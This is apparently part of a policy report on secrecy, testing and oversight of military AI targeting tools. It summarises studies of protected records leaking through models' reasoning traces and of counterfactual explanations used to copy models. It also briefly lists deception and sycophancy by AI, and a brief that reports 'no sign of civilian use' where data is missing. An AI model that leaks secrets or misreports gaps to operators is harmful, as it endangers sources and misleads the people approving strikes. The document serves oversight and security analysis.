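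Newer models still leak protected information in their reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected records appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching on reasoning in one model, Qwen3 8B, cut leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then exposed a record in either the reasoning or the answer. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference. Summarising the reasoning doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed passwords in its answers but often did so in the summaries of its reasoning.

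Auditors face a conflict because a replay record should preserve the chain of thought, which may well contain an intercepted call or an agent's name. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) counts as a possible attacker anyone who later gains access to stored traces, for example through monitoring or review tools.

An explanation could also reveal secrets to colleagues who are not cleared to know them. Fortune (2026) points out that intelligence agencies give analysts only the secrets they need, and that this arrangement breaks down if every analyst has an AI assistant with access to all of them. So far, language models on classified networks have processed secret documents but have not been trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train the models on surveillance reports. Aalok Mehta, who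 directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warns in myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military users who lack the necessary clearance.

### Cues, thresholds and weaknesses

An explanation that shows which cues a model relies on could help an enemy fool it, even without a copy of the whole model. A heat map centred on the tyre tracks in the yard photograph, for example, would suggest how to cause false detections. Similarly, an enemy who knew how many civilian deaths a commander may accept for a given target could arrange its sites around that threshold.

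A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. If the ranking tool nominates every site that scores at least 50, it might report that the site with 63 points would have dropped off the list with one fewer intercepted call. A reviewer could learn from this how much the nomination depends on a single call, but an enemy could also learn where the threshold is. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, researchers used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model of census data, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Other researchers used counterfactuals to recover entire decision trees exactly. The devil's advocate that Suh and colleagues proposed for officers would describe such small changes, which would be one of its most useful features but also one of the most revealing to an adversary.

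The case for secrecy is strongest for known weaknesses. If an enemy learns from a test report that the detector misses half of all launchers in falling snow, it can move launchers when snow is forecast, without querying the system or doing any mathematics. The advantage lasts until engineers fix the fault, which may take months. A single error rate averaged over all conditions reveals much less, but an operator needs the rate for each condition to discount a score on a snowy day, and an inquiry needs it to decide whether relying on the score was reasonable.

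### Harmless fragments

Officials also withhold facts that look harmless, because an adversary could combine them with other facts to learn something damaging, and officials cannot be sure what the adversary already knows. US agencies have long used this reasoning, known as the mosaic argument, to resist disclosure in court.

Several statements can together identify a sensor even if none of them does so alone. Suppose 40 aircraft and satellites could have photographed the yard. A minister tells a legislature that the picture was taken at night, and only 12 of the 40 can do that. An audit report mentions cloud, and only five of those 12 can take pictures through it. A press release gives the hour, when only one of the five was in range.

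AI makes it easier to combine scattered pieces of information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether AI agents that collect such pieces through their tools will put them together into a sensitive conclusion. Four models, each given 1,000 cases, leaked such conclusions in about 89% of their answers, and in 81% with reasoning switched on. Sometimes the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. However, a benchmark supplies the pieces, and an enemy has to find them among many irrelevant and false ones.

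The mosaic argument is sound, but it has no natural limit. Any fact could be the last one an adversary needs, so an official who doesn't have to say what the combined facts would reveal can use the argument to withhold anything. A cleared reviewer, someone outside the unit who is authorised to see the classified material needed for a check, could ask what the combined facts would reveal and which of them are already public. In the example, withholding the hour leaves five possible sensors, so the legislature and the auditor could publish everything else.

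### What a single report gives away

Most extraction attacks require access that a reader of one report doesn't have. Milli and colleagues, for example, chose their own inputs and received numerical gradients in return. An inspector general can't rebuild a neural network from one explanation of one strike, and neither can a spy who steals that explanation. The exception is a simple formula like the ranking score, because a single gradient reveals its weights.

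Membership attacks usually need the same kind of access, but other attacks don't. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get an explanation:

- The system returns one with each answer.
- The attacker derives one from the answers alone.
- Someone else's explanation leaks.
- The attacker has inside access to the model or its training.
- The owner publishes a simplified version of the whole model.

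Sending a report to a cleared reviewer creates only the third kind of risk. The six-hour-old sighting shows that this risk is real, but the usual remedies are encryption, strict access, short retention and a log of who opened the file. Maven has more than 100,000 users. Only some of them can open any given file, but a handful of reviewers would add little to the number of people who might leak it.

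To judge whether secrecy is worthwhile, we should compare the enemy's position with the explanation and without it. Oksuz and colleagues express this as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ what the attacker already knows and $Q$ the number of queries. Withholding an explanation protects only the difference. A crew whose launcher has just been bombed knows where it stood, when the bomb fell and that somebody found it. Telling them that the vehicle looked like a launcher adds almost nothing, while telling them that somebody intercepted a call at 2.10 that morning adds a great deal.

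Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on attacks that use explanations of text or explanations from language models, so the figures for gradients don't carry over to written rationales. A written rationale contains no gradients, and because it may leave out what caused the answer, it can mislead an enemy about the model as well as an auditor. The intelligence it quotes is therefore almost the only reason to keep it secret. An editor can remove the quotations, but that also removes the part a reviewer can check.

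Blurring numerical explanations before release has had mixed results. According to the same review, the methods in *DeepLeak* cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another study, a simple distortion of the explanations changed the success of an extraction attack by less than one percentage point.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle and generally publish their ciphers so that outsiders can find the faults. The principle suggests an obvious objection to secret military AI, that a system is bad if it works only while nobody understands it.

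A cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, but this principle applies only partly to learned models. A model has nothing like a cipher's key, which is short and random, and which soldiers can replace soon after a capture. The model's weights hold the cues it relies on, traces of its training data and its blind spots all together, so an army can't publish the design and keep only a small secret. Replacing the weights means training again, and a new model that learns from the same photographs will probably share many of the old one's faults. Publication also helps models less than it helps ciphers. Cryptographers can retire a broken cipher, but nobody knows how to build a vision model that no input can fool, and outsiders might well find faults faster than engineers could fix them.

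Cryptographers' habit of assuming that the enemy knows a lot does transfer to AI models. Shokri and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they let their attacker know the model's architecture and training settings. An army could likewise test a detector on the assumption that the enemy has a copy. If the detector then performs badly, commanders should want a second sensor or a better detector rather than stricter secrecy, because an enemy may learn what triggers it by watching what gets bombed. Like a published cipher, the rules for using the detector, the way testers examine it and the rank of the officer who must approve a strike can all be public without making the detector easier to fool.

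### Old secrets and hidden mistakes

Military information loses its sensitivity at different speeds. The position of a mobile launcher may be out of date within hours. A threshold stays sensitive until commanders change it. A weakness in a model stays sensitive until engineers fix it, which may be after the army retires the model if its successor has the same fault. An informer may be in danger for life if their identity is revealed.

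Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification required officials to set a date or event for declassification, with a default of ten years if they couldn't name one. That is a long time for software that users may replace within months. According to a Pentagon memo covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), outdated classification and declassification procedures cause "dysfunction" and are "endangering" the department's mission.

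The 2009 order also forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. This is hard to enforce, because the official who decides may be the one who would be embarrassed, and outsiders can't object to the classification of a document they have never seen. A useful test is who would learn something new from disclosure. If the strike on the yard killed a family, the neighbours and the missile crew already know. The enemy would learn very little from an admission, but the public at home would learn a great deal. But if the mistake happened because the detector takes fuel lorries for launchers, the enemy can use that fact until engineers fix the fault. An inquiry could publish the deaths and its verdict on the commander's conduct straight away, give the technical cause to reviewers with security clearance, and publish that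 cause after the repair. Withholding the deaths as well because the technical cause is secret would protect the people who made the mistake.

Secrecy can also prolong a weakness. If operators and testers in other units never hear about the fuel lorries, nobody will press for a repair, and the enemy may discover the fault first.

The ratings below are judgements about a system still in use. Anything released to the public also reaches the enemy.

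| Information | Case for withholding it from the public | From other military users | From a cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's existence and the rules for its use | Weak | None | None |
| Weights of a detector or ranking formula | Strong | Strong | Weak, though being able to run the model may be enough |
| Training images and reports from secret sensors | Strong | Strong | Moderate, since a sample may be enough |
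| Names of agents and means of interception | Very strong, sometimes for decades | Very strong | Moderate, since the source's reliability and the date may be enough |
| Cues and thresholds | Strong until they change | Weak for operators, who need them to judge a score | Weak |
| Specific weaknesses | Very strong until repaired | Weak for operators, who need the warning | None |
| Overall error rate | Weak to moderate | None | None |
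| Written rationale or chain of thought | Strong where it contains intelligence, otherwise weak | The same | Weak |
| Civilian deaths in a past strike | Weak | None | None |

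## What testers, lawyers and suppliers can see

Testers, military lawyers and software companies have access to some secret information, so they may catch faults that the public never hears about. But each has only part of the information. A tester may have the detector but no record of how it performed in the war. A lawyer may have a test report but not the software, and the company that built a language model usually can't see what soldiers ask it.

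### Testing a detector that stays the same

Before a unit receives the vehicle detector, testers can run it on photographs whose contents they know. Suppose they use 400 pictures of launchers and 10,000 of other vehicles. The detector flags 360 of the launchers and 100 of the other vehicles, so it finds 90% of launchers, give or take three points, and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. Those rates should hold as long as nobody changes the detector and the pictures from the front resemble the test pictures.

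How often an operator can believe a flag is a separate question, because it also depends on how common launchers are.

| Place | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile base | 100 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Rural province | 10 | 9,990 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Testers can measure its two error rates in advance, but someone with current intelligence has to estimate how many launchers are in the area. Likewise, if testers calibrated the 0.83 score on pictures from missile bases, it will be far too high in the province.

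### Testing a language model

Language models are harder to test because they do many different tasks and suppliers keep replacing them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the old approach of testing once and deploying forever is therefore obsolete. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better, but the wide range is a good reason not to assume that one result applies to another model or task.

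Suppose testers want to show that fewer than 1% of a model's briefs contain an invented statement about civilians. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no such statement in $n$ briefs would be

$$0.99^{\,n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails on fewer than 1% of briefs, testers need to check about 300 briefs without finding a single failure. If an analyst takes two hours to compare each brief with its sources, the test takes 600 hours, or nearly four weeks for a team of four. If one brief fails, the testers need about 475 briefs in total, with no other failures.

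All that work covers one kind of error in one kind of brief from one version of one model. When the supplier releases a new version, the testers can reuse the same 300 cases, but somebody still has to read the new answers.

Combining models makes testing even harder. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, the chain is right only about 90% of the time, assuming that any error spoils the result and that errors are independent. They may not be independent, because an agent that receives a fluent but mistaken summary may be more likely to make a mistake of its own. Testers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as its parts.

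### The orders of January and June 2026

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that leaves little time for such tests. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department's AI office to ensure that units can get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

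Hegseth argued that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He has a point, because if a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, staff are left using the worse model while the new one is tested. But without a test, nobody knows whether the new model makes fewer mistakes on military work. The strategy calls for operator feedback within days and for measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but not for error rates. Operator feedback will miss most of the errors that operators don't notice.

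The White House put more emphasis on testing on June 5th, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy, alongside faster adoption. Agencies must test their AI systems and ensure that they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

NSPM-11 defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions". Robustness also includes performance outside the conditions for which a system was intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes, and to correct it. To monitor outcomes, somebody would have to record what was in the buildings the software flagged, including those nobody struck. NSPM-11 doesn't list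 explainability, so an agency could comply while using a model that no one can explain.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the testing clause as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. Kane and Chaudhry think NSPM-11 mostly continues the policy of adopting AI first and building the necessary systems later. They object that it doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or fund that work, and that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. The last point is wrong because the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. NSPM-11 does require the defence secretary (through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to write test methods. But it doesn't name anyone to test each new model, and it leaves Hegseth's strategy in place, so their main criticism stands.

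According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, and Trump's approach brings the testing in-house. In-house testers can use secret data and realistic tasks, which a civilian body mostly can't, but they work for the organisation that wants to use the model.

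Trump set deadlines for most of this work, and the main ones have now passed.

| What Trump ordered | Due | What the public can expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| An update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 | Probably the text, since the current version is public |
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | NSPM-11 doesn't require publication |
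| An annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Nothing, because the annex is classified |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | 3 October | Publication only "where appropriate" |

The update of Directive 3000.09 was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a narrower revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to have been announced by early October. Officials could finish the governance policy and the testing methods without telling the public. The reports that NSPM-11 requires go to White House officials and others in the executive branch.

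Hegseth's strategy called for first demonstrations of its priority projects, including the agent network, within six months. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office then had 94 people. Hegseth argued that it did redundant work that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cut to save over $300 million a year. The armed services still test weapons with their own teams,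 but those teams belong to the services that want the weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results of the staffing cut in the first half of 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises its findings. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions before the cut, and staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. It was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

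Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the GAO identified no case in which troops received a system with an undetected fault. The figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how much AI the office examines. But its remaining staff told the GAO that they now handle more programmes, often outside their own fields. The office is short of electronic-warfare specialists, so it is unlikely to have people to spare for 300 intelligence briefs each time a supplier updates its model.

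The office has also withdrawn its public reports, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them. Testers elsewhere in the Pentagon can still read them. An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is the mosaic argument again, and it is reasonable for a new report that describes an unrepaired weakness but much weaker for reports that were online for years, since an enemy has had time to copy them.

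Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons may move closer to the people who use them. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would also give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Testers inside such a command would know how soldiers use the equipment, but they would report to the same commander as the people waiting for it.

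### What a weapons lawyer needs to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty. The United States isn't, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

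Decision support may fall outside these reviews because it doesn't fire anything. States don't routinely review maps or binoculars, which also help soldiers choose targets. But software that proposes most of the targets and sets their order influences who dies at least as much as a missile's guidance does, and one could fairly call that a method of warfare. The treaty doesn't define "means or method", so each state decides what counts.

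Recent US practice leans towards the narrow reading, at least for defences against drones. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and exempted non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If officials applied that rule to language models, someone would have to test each new version to find out whether the change was material.

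Directive 3000.09 has a similar limit, because it covers autonomy in weapon systems, and a program that ranks targets for a person to approve need not be part of a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces the directive to 2012. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the gap in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered an update to the directive. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision support systems. Even for weapons, outsiders learn little about these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

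William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes it for granted that lawyers will review decision support. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems they receive are lawful, within any limits stated in the review or the instructions for use. This is sensible, because a commander can't investigate software during a campaign. But if a state exempts decision support from review, its commanders may be relying on a legal review that never took place.

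A reviewer assesses a weapon in its intended circumstances of use. Boothby argues that for AI these include the task it will perform and the nature, source and quantity of the data it will receive. A lawyer reviewing the tool that wrote the brief about the yard would therefore need to know whether testers had used real intelligence reports, with their gaps and contradictions, or tidy ones written for the test. The lawyer would also need to know what the model writes when nobody has looked for civilians. Under the 1977 treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A model that turns missing information into "no sign of civilian use" reverses that rule, and testers won't find the fault unless they leave information out of some tests.

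Boothby also wants testers to check whether a system will warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. He lists possible causes, including sycophancy, bias, deception by the AI, hacking and corrupted software, and concludes that testers need a complete list and must test for everything on it. That may be achievable for a simple detector, but it isn't for a general language model, because nobody knows all the ways such a model can fail. A reviewer could more realistically ask which failures the testers looked for, how often they found them and which ones they had no time to examine.

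The intended use can also change after the review. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The revision contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, a lawyer who approved a model assuming that a person starts every action would have to review it again before anyone used it to initiate actions, even if the model hadn't changed.

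British policy avoids part of the problem by covering AI in general. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, applies to decision support as well as weapons, and covers a system's whole life. It implements five principles the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. NATO's six principles, from 2021, include "explainability and traceability". The British directive is more useful to a tester because it assigns duties to people in the ministry, whereas each ally decides how to apply NATO's principles.

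Both go further than NSPM-11, which doesn't require anyone to understand why a system produced an output. The difference may be smaller in practice, because "appropriate" understanding could mean anything from a trace of the model's internal activity to a page on its error rates. A British official who buys a commercial language model faces the same technical limits as an American one.

### What suppliers and armed forces hide from each other

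A company that sells a proprietary language model usually keeps its weights and training data secret, because a competitor could copy them. The armed forces keep their prompts and results on classified networks. For a typical arrangement of this kind, the split looks roughly like this:

| Evidence | Supplier | Military testers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Can examine the model, but not while it handles secret prompts | Usually can't examine them |
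| Training data and known faults | Knows much of this | Know what the supplier discloses |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Can't see them | Can see them if the system stores them |
| Whether a brief was correct | Can't find out | Can find out only if someone checks |

If the model invents a statement about civilians in a classified brief, an analyst may notice but be unable to investigate the cause. The supplier's engineers could investigate it, but they may never learn of the error. Civilian customers may not report the same fault, because few of them ask for briefs on weapons such as missile launchers.

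Existing rules treat the supplier mainly as a security risk. Pentagon instructions on AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September 2026. Suppliers must guarantee that they won't share government prompts or use them to train outside models, and they must let designated officials audit the use of their services. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules cover writing software, not targeting, but they show that the Pentagon considers it practical to record model versions.

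In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over who may set limits on a model's use. Hegseth's January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of company policies that could restrict lawful military applications. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Kane and Chaudhry write that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

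The Pentagon has a serious argument that commanders answer to elected leaders and the law, while a company answers mainly to its owners, and that an army can't plan a campaign around software a supplier might withdraw halfway through. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible.

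The best argument for a supplier's limits is that a model may be too unreliable for some lawful uses. The company has tested the model longest and probably knows its faults best. If it expects the model to fail without a person checking, refusing to sell it for that purpose is ordinary caution, much as an engine maker might refuse to certify a car engine for aircraft. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where a model that worked perfectly could do the most harm. A supplier could also address unreliability by giving the Pentagon its test results and letting officials decide, although under the January strategy those officials are supposed to treat delay as the greater risk.

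Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the use of Claude for decision support. Planners who asked it to rank a thousand targets would have stayed within a ban on fully autonomous weapons as long as a person approved each strike, even if the approval took 20 seconds. A supplier that can't see the prompts also can't tell whether its customer is keeping to the contract. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and testers can detect those refusals before they accept the model. But whether the model refuses depends on what is in the prompt, and a request to rank 212 sites needn't mention what will happen to the top-ranked site.

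The government also wants rapid updates and control over every material change. It can have both only if its own staff can work out what each update changes. With eight suppliers, the 300-brief test grows to 2,400 briefs and 4,800 hours of checking for each round of new models. But having more suppliers also makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company and lets staff compare different models' answers.

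### Whether reliability can replace explanation

If nobody can get a dependable explanation from a model, armed forces might rely on its test results instead, as Wood's case for trusting opaque systems would allow. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about 70 years because patients got better, although nobody knew how it worked. An explanation can also be false, as the cue experiments showed, while a count of missed launchers at least measures something that matters to the detector's users.

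Boothby doubts that good test results are enough, because a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrously wrong answers. He accepts that humans err too, and more often as war gets faster. But he thinks people can usually identify a human mistake and learn from it, whereas they may never find out what went wrong inside the software. This gives human decision-makers slightly too much credit, since officers sometimes misremember or invent their reasons. Still, an inquiry can question an officer, compare the answers with other people's, and retrain or remove the officer.

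The launcher test shows how far a reliability figure can carry. A system's overall success rate is an average over conditions:

$$R = \sum_c p_c\, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the detector's success rate in condition $c$, and $p_c$ is the share of cases in which that condition occurs. Suppose 380 of the 400 launcher pictures showed clear weather and 20 showed snow. The detector found 350 of the launchers in clear weather, or 92%, and 10 of those in snow, or 50%. Its overall rate is 90%, but if snow is falling in 40% of cases during a winter campaign, it will find about 75%. The 50% figure is uncertain, because 20 pictures leave a margin of error of about 22 points.

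Reporting the rate for each condition largely answers the worry about snow. A condition that nobody tested, such as a new kind of netting, is harder to deal with because it has no $r_c$. NSPM-11 calls for robustness outside intended conditions in recognition of this problem, but testers can't sample conditions they haven't thought of. Antibiotics are a closer comparison here than aspirin, because bacteria become resistant and last year's success rate stops being a safe guide. Headaches don't adapt to aspirin in this way.

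Explanations can help testers decide what to try next. If attribution suggests that the detector relies on tyre tracks, they can photograph launchers on concrete, which leaves no tracks, and lorries on soft ground, which does. If the detector then misses the launchers and flags the lorries, they have found a fault that 10,000 ordinary pictures might not have revealed. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably wrong, and they have lost little time. Explanations needn't always be faithful to be useful, because the evidence of a fault comes from the test.

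Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different uses, requiring near certainty for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Such thresholds seem workable for a detector whose weights stay fixed for a whole campaign. They seem much less so for a language model that writes briefs, because under the January strategy a new version could replace it about as soon as four analysts finished reading their 300 briefs.

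## What legislatures, courts and the public can find out

The testers and lawyers who examine military AI mostly work for the department that wants to use it. Congress, the courts and the press are outside the department, and the Pentagon's inspector general, though part of it, has some legal independence from its leaders. If the strike on the yard killed a family, all four could try to find out whether the software was at fault, but secrecy would stop them at different points.

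### What Congress can ask for

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office gives them access to secrets. Their staff do, and officials can exclude even cleared staff from the most sensitive programmes. A member might therefore hear a classified briefing about the yard without their own engineer or lawyer in the room, and couldn't ask an outside expert afterwards whether the answers made sense. The officials who give the briefing also choose what goes into it. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Ashley Deeks called this dependence on the executive a weakness of congressional oversight. Members can put questions in writing, as some did after the strike on the school in Minab, but a subpoena usually needs the support of the majority party.

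Reporting duties help because they require officials to tell Congress certain things without being asked. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes several on AI. Under section 1061, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* explains that the notice must identify the system and give the reason for the waiver and its length. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Lawfare points out that the section also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis. But the notices, like the directive, may not cover the tool that ranked the yard 14th.

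Other sections of the act are broader and less precise. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Pentagon team that must write a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the team has until 2028 to assess major systems and then briefs Congress. None of these duties would lead officials to tell Congress that a language model had drafted the brief about the yard.

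Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in subcommittee text dated May 2026, would give the defence secretary a year to update policy on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including systems for target development. The updated policy would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". Section 1501 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, protect soldiers and contractors who report in good faith, and require a way for analysts to get relevant logs and model information quickly.

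| Provision | Status | What Congress receives | Does it cover software that ranks targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Law | Notice of each waiver of the autonomous weapons directive | Only if the software is part of a weapon |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Law | A briefing after the team has assessed major AI systems | Probably, if officials count it as major |
| Fiscal 2027, section 1501 | Proposal | Yearly numbers and trends of AI incidents, 2027 to 2031 | Yes, if somebody reports the error |
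| Fiscal 2027, section 1513 | Proposal | Reports at least twice a year, until the end of 2032, on systems approved, restricted or suspended | Yes, explicitly |

The incident programme would depend on people noticing incidents. If the family died because the brief wrongly reported no sign of civilian use, somebody would have to check the brief against its sources and decide that the software was at fault as well as the officer who approved the strike. A year with few reported incidents could mean that the software worked well or that nobody checked it. Neither section requires units to keep a replay record, so access to logs would be useless if nobody had stored them. Section 1512 of the same text would also make the 30-day target for deploying new models a statutory objective.

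Congress still had to negotiate and pass the fiscal 2027 act when it returned from the November 2026 elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes the negotiated text as unfinished, so the AI sections could still change or disappear. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts and investments.

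Congress's strongest power is its control of spending. In the fiscal 2026 act, it limited funds for a project to connect the armed forces' command networks until the defence secretary supplied a framework for measuring progress. It could also make funding for decision-support systems depend on their error rates. But cutting off a system during a war would be drastic, and some of the money may bypass the annual spending bills. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the wider funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

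Legislators could also question the suppliers. However, Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests.

### The inspector general's review of civilian harm

An inspector general can examine files that most legislators never see. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, and in 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of that plan on 13 May.

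By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the civilian-protection centre that Congress had ordered the department to run. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then the Army had stopped funding a database of civilian harm, the steering committee had stopped meeting and many staff had left or moved to other jobs. The department completed none of the objectives by its deadline of September 2025. The inspectors concluded that it "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

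The evaluation of the plan did not cover any AI system, but some of its findings matter for AI. The database was supposed to hold incident reports in a standard form, which would have made it easier to compare civilian deaths with the targets that software had recommended. It was far from ready, since users who tested it had found it unusable. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff copied terms from intelligence doctrine into other publications, but doctrine is only advice, and nobody standardised how confident an officer must be before identifying a target. One command could therefore accept "probably a launcher" as sufficient while another did not. The Joint Staff replied that setting such levels had never been part of the plan.

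Policy officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the software that tracked the plan's progress. By law, the defence secretary can also stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though the inspector general must then report this to Congress. The public version of the evaluation also omits some unclassified passages because the department had marked them as not releasable outside the executive branch. The Department of War OIG lists 14 open recommendations from another of its evaluations online, but the first few entries show only "Report is Classified" in place of the text.

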